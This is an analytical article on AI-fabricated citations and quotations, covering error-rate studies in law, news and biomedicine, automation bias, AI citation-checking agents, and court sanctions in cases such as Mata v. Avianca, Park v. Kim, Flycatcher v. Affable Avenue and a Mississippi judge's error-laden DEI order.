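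Newer models are not always more accurate. Liu and colleagues gave 92 legal drafting tasks to eight versions of ChatGPT and checked more than 8,000 of the resulting citations. They counted a citation as false only if the case did not exist or the name and reference belonged to different cases. Early versions invented or mismatched about 25% of their citations. The rate fell to 1.23% with a 2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1, from late 2025. One possible reason is that newer models cite more obscure cases. The typical case cited by GPT-3.5 was a landmark with more than 500 later citations, while for GPT-4o the figure was as low as 105. A lawyer is less likely to recognise an obscure case, and so less likely to notice that the citation is wrong.

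*From Process to Evidence* (2026) reviews this research and concludes that tests of legal AI appear slowly and measure different things. That seems right, so the published rates are a poor guide to any current product.

### Error rates in news and science

For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) had journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assess how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). Major accuracy problems affected 20% (EBU, 2025). Gemini did much worse than the others, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing.

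The 45% figure is easy to misuse. A missing link and an invented detail can both count as significant problems, and the study tested assistants answering questions from scratch, not summarising a transcript a reporter supplied. The tools had also been improving. According to the full EBU report, the share of answers with a significant problem had fallen from 51% to 37% since the BBC's earlier test. This is the only direct comparison over time, and it covers only the BBC's own material.

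In a newer study, Forum AI, a company co-founded by a former head of news partnerships at Meta, put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, according to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*. Forum AI also found that the answers that looked most professional, with the strongest-looking citations, were the most likely to contain "buried factual errors". But it graded the answers with its own AI model, so its findings need independent confirmation.

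Scientists have better evidence on invented sources, because databases list most of the works scientists cite. For *Fabricated citations* (2026), Topaz, Roguin and Gupta used automated checks to examine 2.5 million biomedical papers published between January 2023 and February 2026. They counted a reference as fabricated if its title matched no existing publication. Among the 97.1 million references they could check, they found 4,046 fabricated ones in 2,810 papers, according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations*. The share of papers with a fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

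AI probably caused most of the rise in fabricated references, since the rise began in mid-2024 as AI writing tools spread, but Topaz and colleagues note that fraud and paper mills also produce them. Their count excludes real papers cited for findings they do not contain. The count also shows how little peer review catches. At the time of the audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers.

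### Why checking a sample is not enough

If each citation has a 1% chance of being false and errors are independent, a filing with 30 citations has about a 26% chance of containing at least one false citation, and a filing with 60 has about a 45% chance. But errors tend to cluster, because one careless author or one weak passage produces several. At the same error rate, clustering leaves fewer filings with errors but more errors in each affected filing.

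A busy partner might check a few of the 60 at random. If $k$ of them are false and the partner checks five, the chance that all five are sound is

$$\binom{60-k}{5}\Big/\binom{60}{5}.$$

Suppose that 14 of the 60 citations are false, the same proportion as in *Flycatcher*, a New York case that the next section covers. If the partner checks five, there is a 25% chance of missing all the false ones. Checking ten reduces that chance to about 5%. But if only one citation is false, checking five misses it 92% of the time. To have a 95% chance of catching it, the partner would have to check 57 of the 60, so sampling would save almost no work.

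A spot check is therefore a decent way to detect a careless filing, but it can easily miss a false citation. It is useful to judges and opposing lawyers, because finding one fabrication is reason enough to check everything else. The person who signs needs every citation to be right, because one invented case can lead to a sanction and one invented quotation can defame somebody.

Lone errors, which sampling is least likely to catch, also seem to be common. In the biomedical audit, 4,046 fabricated references were spread over 2,810 papers. At least 1,574 of those papers (56%) must have contained exactly one, because the total would otherwise have been higher.

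### Why readers stop looking

Even a person who means to check everything may not check it well. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and to look less hard for evidence against it. The best experiments on professionals come from medicine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Experience helped, but even the most experienced group's accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

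Training may not stop readers from missing AI errors. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a course on using AI. The doctors worked through six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. That group scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the doctors given sound advice.

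These results probably apply best to marking and judging, where the professional also has to form a view of the material after seeing the software's suggestion. A lawyer can check a citation by opening the case, so the bias is more likely to affect whether they check at all. Few experiments have studied that decision. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) notes that lawyers in the early sanctions cases repeatedly said they did not know AI could fabricate information, or had thought of it as something like Westlaw. Decades of reliable databases had led them to expect that a citation on the screen was real.

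Encountering fabricated citations may make people check more. In the survey of 380 law students in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, those who had come across fabricated citations reported checking more often. But students who check more will also find more fabrications, so the survey can't show whether the experience made them more careful. Most people check very little. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reports that across 27 countries and territories, only 4% of people said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original source, compared with 19% for search engines.

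People also become worse at finding errors as the errors become rarer. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images resembling luggage scans. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. In 2013, Karla Evans and colleagues found a similar effect among radiologists by slipping cases of breast cancer into their ordinary workload. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers, but only 12% when they read the same images in a session where half of the cases were cancers.

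More accurate AI systems are still worth having. In Wolfe's figures, when the share of images containing a tool fell from 50% to 1%, the share with a missed tool fell from 3.5% (7% of 50%) to 0.3% (30% of 1%). The number of missed tools fell by a factor of only about 12, while the number of tools fell by a factor of 50, because each remaining tool was much more likely to be missed. Checking a citation is less tiring than searching an image, and a written routine that requires someone to open every source depends less on alertness. But such a routine is hard to keep up when the last 200 citations were all fine.

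### Asking a second AI system

One way to save effort is to have another AI system do the checking. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) analysed 153 accounts that people posted on Reddit about using AI for legal problems. A minority compared answers from several models, while most accounts mentioned no checking. Lawyers have also tried asking a model to check its own answers. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the New York case that made fake citations famous in 2023, a lawyer asked ChatGPT whether a case it had given him was real, and ChatGPT replied that it was.

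Liu and colleagues tested stronger checkers, AI agents with access to web search and CourtListener. They gave the agents 1,000 excerpts from genuine appeal briefs, half with planted errors, and 300 AI-written accounts of what cases had decided. The agent running on GPT-5 found 84.4% of the false passages, up from 58.2% without the search tools, but only 40.8% of the passages it flagged were false. A newer agent, Claude Code with Anthropic's Opus 4.8, was correct in 76.1% of its flags but found only 62.8% of the false passages.

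At its 84.4% detection rate, GPT-5 would miss about two of the 14 false citations in a filing, and would catch all 14 only about 9% of the time ($0.844^{14}$) if the misses were independent. An ordinary brief has far fewer errors than the test, so an even larger share of the flags would be false alarms. The agents did better on some kinds of error than others. GPT-5 caught 95.2% of altered quotations, 83.2% of misrepresented decisions and 52.8% of wrong page references, which were harder to check because free databases often lack the official page numbers.

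Some agents also flagged genuine citations as fabricated because the database didn't contain them. The agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of the 132 genuine citations that CourtListener could not match, and the one running on GPT-5 flagged 25%. A lawyer who deleted every flagged citation would lose genuine authorities along with the fabricated ones.

An AI checker can still help before a human check by finding the passage a citation refers to and putting it beside the claim, so the lawyer spends time reading instead of searching. The agents also found more than ten citation errors that lawyers had made in the original briefs, all filed before 2022. But a clean report does not replace reading the source, and it encourages automation bias by giving the lawyer a reason to skip that step.

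### Whether checking uses up the time saved

The legal scholar Joshua Yuvaraj thinks that lawyers often gain very little from generative AI once they check its output properly. In *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), he argues that any gain in efficiency correspondingly increases the need to check the output by hand. He expects this need to persist because the models have no connection to the facts their text describes, and because nobody can see how they reached a particular answer. Lawyers also owe the court duties of honesty that rule out relying on unchecked output.

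The argument can be written as a simple condition. If a task takes $m$ hours by hand, $a$ hours with AI before checking and $v$ hours to check, AI saves time only when

$$a+v<m.$$

Yuvaraj claims that $v$ is usually large enough to cancel most of the gain. One reply is that much of the checking is not extra work, because a lawyer who finds cases by hand also has to read them. Suppose a brief takes ten hours, seven for research and drafting and three for reading the cases it cites. If AI cuts the seven hours to two and the lawyer still reads every case, the brief takes five hours. The saving shrinks if the AI draft cites more cases, as drafts from newer models do in the study by Liu and colleagues. With twice as many cases to read, the brief would take eight hours.

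An experiment also provides evidence against the strong form of the paradox. In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues had 127 law students do realistic legal tasks with and without AI. The students were 34% to 140% more productive with AI on most of the tasks. When they used Vincent AI, a tool that retrieves legal sources before answering, they submitted about as many hallucinations as they did without AI. The result is strong, but the students were not signing anything and faced no sanction, so they may have checked less than Yuvaraj thinks a lawyer must.

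The condition also leaves out gains in quality. STARA, the research tool in the study by Afane and colleagues, took about 3.3 hours to answer one question for all fifty states, and it found provisions that the government's lawyers had missed. It cites a source with each answer so that a lawyer can check it. The researchers' view of the commercial tools in the same study is closer to Yuvaraj's. Both companies advertise fifty-state surveys in minutes, but the researchers think extensive manual corrections could cancel that advantage.

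Whether the paradox holds for a task depends on how much effort checking takes compared with doing the work. It is weakest for finding sources, where a few minutes of reading can confirm the result of hours of searching. It is strongest for marking an essay, where a proper check means marking it again, so $v$ is close to $m$.

The condition also assumes that the person who saves the time does the checking. When lawyers or litigants file without checking, opposing lawyers, law clerks and judges have to do it instead, and Liu and colleagues cite several courts that consider these other people badly placed to do so. Faster drafting will probably also increase the number of filings, so the total time spent on checking could rise even if the error rate falls.

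## Lawyers' filings and the duty to read what is cited

US courts have responded to unchecked briefs by insisting that the lawyer who files a brief must check it. Rule 11 already requires a reasonable inquiry into whether existing law supports the arguments, so the courts did not need a new rule. Most disputes since 2023 have been about what that inquiry includes when software found the cases or wrote the brief.

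### Reading as the test

The most influential ruling on this duty is *Park v. Kim* (2024), from the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. In a malpractice appeal, the lawyer Jae Lee cited a state court decision that ChatGPT had made up, and she could not produce a copy when the judges asked for one. The court held that Rule 11 requires lawyers, at the very least, to read the authorities they rely on. A fake opinion is not existing law, and a lawyer who hasn't read an opinion cannot know whether an argument based on it is sound. The judges referred Lee to the court's grievance panel.

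Whether a lawyer read the cited case is a good test because it does not depend on the tool. A judge can apply it without deciding how reliable ChatGPT or Westlaw is, or how much the lawyer understood about language models. Most excuses about software are therefore irrelevant to whether the lawyer broke the rule, though they can still affect the penalty.

Rule 11 mainly concerns what the lawyer had done by the time of signing, but the duty of candour continues afterwards. New York's version of that duty forbids lawyers to knowingly make false statements or to leave uncorrected a false statement of material law or fact that they made earlier. Once an opponent points out a fake case, the lawyer knows about it and commits a separate breach by saying nothing.

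Courts differ on how much fault a sanction requires. An opponent who wants Rule 11 sanctions must first give the lawyer 21 days to withdraw the filing. The lawyer gets no such chance when a judge raises the matter, so the Second Circuit requires the judge to find bad faith. The Fifth Circuit asks whether the lawyer behaved reasonably, and good intentions are no defence. Federal courts also have an inherent power to punish abuse of their proceedings, but they ordinarily must find bad faith to use it.

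### *Mata* and *Ayinde*

*Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline, set the pattern in 2023. Chief Judge Elrod (2026) recounts in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* that the passenger's brief cited seven cases that did not exist. One of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, listed a real judge among those who had supposedly decided it. When the court asked for copies, the lawyers filed opinions that ChatGPT had written.

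In *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.* (2023), Judge Castel imposed a single $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm. He said the record would have looked quite different if they had admitted what they had done when the airline first questioned the cases. Castel compared AI assistance with the help that lawyers get from juniors and databases, and did not treat it as improper in itself, but he held that existing rules give lawyers a "gatekeeping role" over whatever they file.

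The English Divisional Court took much the same position in *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025), where it dealt with two cases together. In one, a barrister for a homeless man had cited five nonexistent cases. In the other, a claim for about £89 million against a bank, 18 of the 45 cited cases did not exist. The client had done that research himself with AI tools, and his solicitor had relied on it without checking. The court held that lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research have the same responsibility as those who rely on a trainee's work or an internet search.

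Judges in England, which has no close equivalent of Rule 11, enforce lawyers' duties to the court through costs orders, referrals to the professional regulators and, in the worst cases, contempt proceedings. The Divisional Court said the barrister's conduct was serious enough for contempt proceedings but decided against them, partly because she was very junior and partly because of unanswered questions about her supervision. It referred her and the solicitor to their regulators.

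The problem continued after the warning. Later in 2025 an immigration judge, Mark Blundell, found that a barrister for two Honduran sisters seeking asylum had cited some cases that did not exist and others that were irrelevant to his argument. Blundell thought it overwhelmingly likely that the barrister had used generative AI and had tried to hide it at the hearing.

### *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*

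The most severe of the well-documented American sanctions came in a New York trademark case. Flycatcher, a toy company, had sued Affable Avenue and many other sellers. On 20 June 2025 Affable's lawyer, Steven Feldman, filed a brief asking the court to dismiss the claims. Two days later Joel MacMull, who represented another defendant, emailed Feldman a list of false citations in the brief and asked him to withdraw it.

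Feldman replied that he had lost access to a legal database and could not verify some of the citations. He asked MacMull to check a corrected draft, and later falsely claimed that he had already told the court about the errors. MacMull then wrote to the judge.

Judge Failla writes in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC* that Feldman said under oath that he found cases through Google, ran some of the arguments through vLex (a research tool with AI features), put the brief through an AI citation checker called Paxton, and then had AI check it again. He never checked the citations himself. When the judge asked how a quarter of his cases came to be nonexistent, he corrected the figure to 14 out of 60.

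Feldman suggested that the automated checks had introduced the errors. Failla did not believe him, and added that the explanation would not have helped him even if it were true, because he would still have cited cases without reading them. None of the three rounds of AI review involved comparing a citation with the decision it referred to.

He then repeated the error twice. When ordered to explain himself, he filed a response that compared lawyers to the scribes of ancient Assyria and included a quotation attributed to *Mata* that does not appear in the decision. The judge found the words in an article on a law firm's website. On 18 July she told him that he had to know how to verify a case without AI. Three weeks later he filed a proposed reply brief citing *Himmelstein v. Comcast of the D.C.*, which does not exist. The real *Himmelstein* decision he meant to cite was in the opposing brief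 he was answering, and he had cited it correctly in an earlier letter.

On 5 February 2026 the judge struck Affable's filings and entered default judgment against it, so Affable lost without a ruling on whether Flycatcher's claims were valid. Damages remained to be decided. She also allowed MacMull to claim his costs from Feldman. MacMull asked for $43,086.59, and in October she awarded $38,877.59 after cutting his fees by 10%, mainly because Feldman practised alone and had limited means, according to the National Law Review (2026). At MacMull's rate of $575 an hour, the fees he claimed imply about 73 hours of work. *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that she noted Feldman had given the lawyers who exposed him the "runaround" when they tried to collect directly.

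Failla could find bad faith without proof that Feldman knew the cases were fake, because she relied on conscious avoidance, a criminal-law doctrine that covers people who are aware of a high probability that something is true and deliberately avoid confirming it. She found that Feldman knew his use of AI was likely to produce false citations. That inference is very strong for the second and third filings, because by then both MacMull and the judge had told him so. It is weaker for the original brief, since a lawyer who runs three checks might sincerely, if foolishly, think they work. But he had told MacMull that he could not verify some of the citations he had filed, and he admitted that he could have used Westlaw or Lexis at a bar association library.

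### Whether the client should lose

Failla relied on *Link v. Wabash Railroad* (1962) to make Affable bear the consequences. In that case, the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of a man's injury claim after his lawyer missed a conference. The Court reasoned that a client chooses the lawyer and is bound by what the lawyer does. Otherwise the opponent, who did not choose that lawyer, would suffer for the delay. A client can sue a negligent lawyer for malpractice. *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026), a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, suggests the same remedy.

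That remedy may not be worth much to Affable. A malpractice claimant generally has to prove that a competent lawyer would have got a better result, which means arguing the lost case after all. New York does not require lawyers to carry malpractice insurance, and the judge had reduced MacMull's fees because Feldman could not easily pay them.

The text of Rule 11 also gives the client some support, because it bars courts from imposing a monetary sanction on a represented party for a lawyer's baseless legal arguments, presumably because clients cannot evaluate them. A default judgment is not formally a monetary sanction, but it can cost the client far more than one.

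Failla made no finding that Affable knew about the false citations. She considered lesser penalties and concluded that Feldman would probably reoffend. But removing him and giving Affable time to find another lawyer would have dealt with that risk too. The default judgment seems hard to justify unless Affable knew about the warnings and kept him on.

Clients often do not know that their lawyer has misused AI. In an Alabama case, Judge Anna Manasco found that a lawyer named Joshua Watkins had lied about keeping his clients informed of his AI misuse, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI "Hallucinated Cases" Lead to $47K Sanctions* (2026). One client, Dulce Rivera, said he had never told her about the trouble it was causing in her family's case. Clients cannot respond to a problem by changing lawyers if they never hear about it, so before considering ending a case, judges could send the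 order about the misuse directly to the client or require proof that the lawyer has done so.

### What makes courts lenient

In *Mercante v. Tarzia*, the Brooklyn defamation case decided in October 2026, by contrast, the content creator's lawyer admitted that he had used an AI tool to find cases without checking them, and he withdrew the fake citation when the other side challenged it. Judge Brodie held that he had violated Rule 11 but imposed no sanction.

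The ruling is less lenient than it sounds. A magistrate judge (a junior federal judge who handles preliminary matters) had already decided to give the lawyer a warning, and Brodie could overturn that decision only if it was clearly wrong or contrary to law. According to Greenberg Traurig, she added that the magistrate judge could well have sanctioned the lawyer for "egregious mis-citations". Rule 11 allows a court to impose a sanction but limits it to what will deter a repetition, so a judge who thinks a warning will be enough can stop there.

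Another New York magistrate judge declined to fine lawyers over fake citations in August 2025, after finding that the error was unintentional and that one of them was grieving for her husband, according to Smith's *NY Judge Declines Monetary Sanctions Over Fake AI Citations* (2025). Tricia Lindsay, a New York lawyer and former state senate candidate, had no comparable explanation. When asked how invented cases got into two of her briefs, she described her "typical" process, which supposedly included checking every citation by hand. The court fined her $2,500, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026).

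Judges also consider whether a lawyer has learned from earlier mistakes. The Volokh Conspiracy's *It Will Be Your Name and License on the Line, Not Chatgpt's* (2026) describes a Pennsylvania lawyer named Rajan, whom a court caught citing a made-up case in 2026. He asked for a "modest" penalty of $950, although a judge had already sanctioned him for the same thing and he had paid more than $73,000 in sanctions to date. He blamed opposing counsel, a deadline and his lack of courtroom experience. Judge Kai Scott replied that Rajan had been a lawyer for nearly 40 years and could have asked for more time.

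Honesty about what happened and prompt correction seem to matter more than the number of false citations. It is hard to be sure, because lawyers who lie about fake cases also tend to keep filing them. The dollar amounts are not very informative, because several quite different lapses have cost $2,500 and the additional consequences, such as suspension or removal from the case, usually do more damage.

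### False quotations from real cases

Heather Hersh's reply brief to the Fifth Circuit shows why checking that cited cases exist is not enough. She was defending a colleague against sanctions for suing without investigating his client's claims. In February 2026, Chief Judge Jennifer Elrod listed 16 fabricated quotations in the brief and five other serious misrepresentations. Nearly all the quotations were attributed to real decisions, including well-known Supreme Court cases on sanctions. The brief also described one decision as reversing a sanctions award when it had affirmed one.

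Hersh said she had relied on publicly available versions of the cases. The judges checked the case summaries on the free websites she named and found none of the quotations. She admitted using AI only when the judges asked her directly, and said she had used it just to organise her arguments and shorten paragraphs. The court fined her $2,500 and said it would probably have imposed a lesser sanction if she had been more forthcoming.

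Her colleague had won the appeal a month earlier. The court threw out the sanctions against him because he needed a better opportunity to defend his investigation. Lawyers sometimes defend invented quotations by saying that the argument they support is right. Kathryn Williams, one of the lawyers in a Mississippi case discussed below, pointed out that her fake cases were cited for correct statements of law. The judge gave her no credit, adopting an Alabama court's description of such an outcome as "a stroke of pure luck". The Alabama court had worried that leniency would encourage lawyers who already feel sure of the law to skip checking their citations. A simpler objection is that the reader still has to find out whether the statement is correct.

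The Sixth Circuit, which hears appeals from Tennessee and three other states, was harsher in *Whiting v. City of Athens* in March 2026. Two lawyers had filed briefs containing more than two dozen fake citations and misrepresentations of fact. When the court ordered them to say whether they had used AI and how they had checked their citations, they challenged the order's validity instead of answering. The court fined them $15,000 each and made them pay the other side's legal fees for the appeal.

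A few weeks later, in *United States v. Farris*, the same court dealt with a lawyer it had appointed to represent a criminal defendant. He had drafted his brief with Westlaw's CoCounsel, a product built for lawyers, and the brief misdescribed real cases. The court removed him, refused to pay him for the work and had another lawyer take over. Criminal defendants have a constitutional right to effective counsel on a first appeal, which may explain why the client fared better than Affable. *Farris* also shows that a court can deal firmly with a lawyer without deciding the case against the client.

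Courts' counts of fake cases leave out much of the misrepresentation of real ones. The judge who fined Lindsay treated a citation as fabricated only if nobody could find the case by name, or if the case was not where she said it was and had nothing to do with her point. He excluded real cases whose holdings she had completely mischaracterised, although he called such citations "grossly misleading", according to The Volokh Conspiracy.

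### Invented testimony in a murder appeal

Lawyers also make factual claims, and the usual advice for getting those right with AI is to give the software the documents. Stephen Aarons did that after taking over the appeal of Oscar Sandoval, whom a New Mexico court had sentenced to life in prison for murdering the mother of his children. Aarons gave ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript of the trial and other case materials, expecting "a bulletproof summary", according to a Reuters report carried by KSL, *Lawyer cites fake witnesses in murder case and blames ChatGPT*.

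The resulting brief contained police testimony that nobody had given and witnesses who did not exist. The invented material appears to have included statements that the gunman wore dark pants and a white shirt. In September 2026 the New Mexico Supreme Court held Aarons in contempt, fined him $5,000 and referred him to a disciplinary board. He told Reuters that he had not understood how far AI could invent facts. A public defender has taken over the appeal.

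A model given a transcript still writes its summary by predicting likely text, and accounts of murder trials often include officers describing what the gunman wore. It is unclear whether ChatGPT processed the whole transcript. Either way, Aarons could have caught the error on his own computer by searching the transcript for each witness's name, which would have shown that some of them never testified.

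Invented testimony may be more dangerous than an invented case. Appeal judges do not hear the witnesses again, so they depend on the trial record and the lawyers' account of it. Invented testimony is also harder to detect, because only people with the transcript can check it, while anyone with a legal database can check a case. Hersh's brief also included an error of this kind, claiming that nobody had served a formal Rule 11 motion on her side when the opponent had served one at least 21 days before filing it.

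### Signing without reading

In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a Louisiana lawyer sued a city in the Northern District of Mississippi over unpaid legal fees, and both sides filed briefs citing fake cases. Kathleen Wilson, who represented the lawyer, used an AI drafting program called First Drafts, and her brief cited two nonexistent cases. Williams, who represented the city, used research software that she knew was not designed to cover Mississippi law. She cited four nonexistent cases in two filings, three of them in a motion arguing that the other side's fees were unreasonable.

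Neither side caught the other's errors. Judge Sharion Aycock found them when she tried to look up the cases. In *Flycatcher*, another defendant's lawyer had checked the citations, but lawyers who never read the cases they cite are unlikely to check their opponent's citations.

Wilson and Williams were from out of state, so each needed a Mississippi lawyer to sponsor her and share responsibility for the case. Wilson discussed her drafts with her sponsor, Shauncey Ridgeway, who did not review the citations. Williams's sponsor, Mark McClinton, had let her add his signature to earlier filings he had not read, and he did not know she was filing these. Neither sponsor knew about the AI. Both admitted violating Rule 11, and the judge found them careless but not in bad faith.

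On 8 June 2026 she removed all four from the case and referred them to their state bars. She fined Ridgeway and McClinton $1,000 each, Wilson $2,500 and Williams $3,500, and barred Wilson and Williams from appearing in that court for two years. Williams's fine was the highest, although she had been open about the source of her errors. Her firm's policy required her to verify the software's output, so she could not plausibly claim not to know about the risk.

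Wilson had apologised at a hearing in January and assured the judge that she would change. In March she filed two more documents with fake authorities in a Louisiana bankruptcy case. Aycock did not count the later filings when setting the penalty, but concluded that the apology had not been sincere.

National Law Review's *Three Strikes and You're Out* describes a more complete failure to read. In a New York case, the plaintiff's lawyer let other people use his court login to file papers he had not written or reviewed. One still contained the chatbot's introduction to its "more coherent version of the text". The court referred him for discipline for giving up duties he could not delegate. The AI text was evidence that he had done so, because any reader would have noticed it.

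Appeal courts have begun to suspend lawyers as well as fine them. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* notes that, five days before the *Withers* order, the Ninth Circuit suspended two immigration lawyers in *LNU v. Blanche*, a ruling that binds later panels of that court.

### People without lawyers

Rule 11 applies to anyone who signs a filing, including people who represent themselves. Judge Scott told Rajan that every lawyer and every self-represented litigant must verify their filings. In practice, judges usually treat self-represented litigants more leniently than lawyers.

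Andrea Tantaros, a former Fox News presenter, is suing the network without a lawyer. After an opponent complained about false citations in her brief, she withdrew some of them, then filed another document with more. Judge Sidney Stein told her she had the same duty as everyone else but only warned that future errors could bring sanctions, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Former Fox Anchor Andrea Tantaros's Court Filings Contained Inaccurate Citations* (2026). A lawyer with that record could have expected a fine. But in a Mississippi case that Elrod cites, a man representing himself against Amazon had to pay what the company spent responding to his fabricated citations.

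English tribunals have been lenient too. In *Harber v HMRC* (2023), a taxpayer appealing a penalty relied on nine tribunal decisions that did not exist. The tribunal accepted that she did not know they were fake or how to check them, and did not punish her.

The argument for leniency toward people without lawyers starts from the wording of the rule, which requires an inquiry that is reasonable "under the circumstances". A tenant facing eviction has no legal training, probably has no Westlaw subscription, and may not know that case databases exist. The candour rules bind only lawyers, who accept them in return for a licence. Many people who represent themselves cannot afford a lawyer, so a fine of a few thousand dollars could force them to drop their case or defence. AI may also help these people, who would often otherwise have to write the brief with no help.

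On the other hand, a fake case wastes as much of the opponent's and the judge's time when a layperson files it as when a lawyer does. The opponent may also be an individual who is paying a lawyer by the hour to search for decisions that don't exist. Checking whether a case exists is not very difficult, since Google Scholar and CourtListener are free, and a person who cannot find a case can leave it out. Judges do not expect laypeople to cite much law. If a client's signature brings a lighter penalty, lawyers may also ghostwrite filings for clients to sign.

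The best compromise seems to be to give lawyers and people who represent themselves the same duty but different penalties for a first breach. People who have never heard of hallucinations learn about them from the warning, which puts them in a position much closer to a lawyer's. Judges could make the warning more useful by naming a free database and explaining how to search it. Courts should still make some allowance for people without lawyers who misstate what a decision held, because law schools spend years teaching students how to work that out.

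Lack of access is a much weaker excuse for lawyers. Feldman was right when he complained to Failla that not everyone can enter the "walled gardens" of Westlaw and Lexis. But the case he needed was a published decision of New York's highest court, and it was the first result in his own Google Scholar search.

### Checks that would have caught the errors

Opening every cited case would have exposed the 14 fake ones in *Flycatcher*, the six in *Withers* and the one in *Mercante*. The lawyer should search by the reference as well as the name, because a fake case's reference often leads to a real decision about something else. For example, the reference Feldman gave for *Himmelstein* leads to a criminal appeal.

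To check a quotation, the lawyer has to search the decision for the exact words. This would have caught Hersh's 16 false quotations and the line that Feldman attributed to *Mata*. Reading the cited passage and checking which side won would have shown that one of the cases Hersh cited affirmed the sanctions it was said to have reversed. Factual claims need a page reference to the record, and someone has to look it up. Aarons could not have supplied a page reference for a witness who never testified.

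Everyone whose name goes on a filing has to see the final version before it is filed. Ridgeway and McClinton could each have asked their co-counsel for copies of the cited cases, and neither Wilson nor Williams could have produced them all if asked. Ridgeway afterwards rightly checked every filing her side had made since the case reached Mississippi and gave the judge a chart of each citation. She found a fake quotation and other misrepresentations that the judge had not mentioned. A lawyer who learns of one false citation should do the same at once, and tell the court and the client without waiting to be asked.

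Reading all 60 authorities in Feldman's brief would have taken him 20 hours at 20 minutes each, while checking that they existed would have taken perhaps two hours.

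## Judges' rulings drafted with AI

Most of the false citations in lawyers' briefs were caught because an opponent or a judge looked them up before anyone acted on them. When a judge makes the error, nobody has the job of catching it before the ruling binds the parties, which happens as soon as the court enters it. The first people with a reason to check the ruling are the lawyers on the losing side, who must then tell the judge who will decide the rest of their case that it contains fabricated material. Rule 11 does not apply to judges, so if the judge refuses to correct the ruling, the losing side usually has to appeal.

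Errors in a ruling can spread before the judge withdraws it. Judge Julien Neals withdrew his ruling in the CorMedix shareholders' case about three weeks after issuing it. By then, shareholders suing another drug company, Outlook Therapeutics, had cited it to support their own claim.

A judge also owes the parties his or her own reasons, even if someone else's would be accurate. In *Bright v. Westmoreland County* (2004), a trial judge dismissed a claim by signing an opinion almost identical to one the defendants' lawyers had drafted. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, sent the case back because it could not tell whether the judge had exercised independent judgement. Two years later it upheld the dismissal, so the first ruling was defective even though its result was right.

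When a law clerk drafts an opinion, the judge can ask why it leaves out a witness and expect an answer from someone who has read the file. A chatbot can also answer that question, but its answer may have little to do with how it produced the draft.

### The order in *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch*

In June 2025 a group of teachers, students, parents and organisations challenged House Bill 1193, a Mississippi law that restricts diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes in public schools and colleges. On 20 July Judge Henry Wingate issued a temporary restraining order, an emergency measure that stopped the state from enforcing the law.

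*5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026) gives the fullest account of the errors in the judge's order. The order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties and two officials whom nobody had sued in those roles. It attributed four phrases to the law that do not appear in it, including "critical race theory". It also relied on declarations (sworn written statements) from four people who, in the appeal court's words, "may not even exist". *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* (Arrington, 2026) reports that the supposed plaintiffs included real organisations, such as the Mississippi Library Association. Checking only that these organisations existed would not have revealed the error.

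The order also claimed, without evidence, that three universities or colleges had already cancelled programmes because of the law. This was probably the most serious error, because plaintiffs seeking an emergency order must show that they are likely to suffer harm that a later ruling could not undo, and cancelled programmes would be good evidence of such harm.

The state's lawyers reported the errors on 22 July. The next day the court replaced the order with a corrected version, still dated 20 July, and removed the original from the docket, the public file of the case. According to News From The States, the state wanted the original back because it expected an appeal and thought the appeal judges would need a complete record. Wingate refused. The ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations* reports that he relied on a rule that allows courts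 to correct "clerical mistakes". A summary by the law firm Ropes & Gray quotes him as saying the court had no obligation to "preserve superseded orders containing clerical errors once corrected".

The corrected order cited *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, supposedly a 1974 decision of the Fourth Circuit. Reporters at Mississippi Today searched for the case that July and could not find it. Nobody removed the citation, and in August Wingate incorporated the corrected order into a preliminary injunction that would block parts of the law until the lawsuit ended.

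### Wingate's explanation and his new checks

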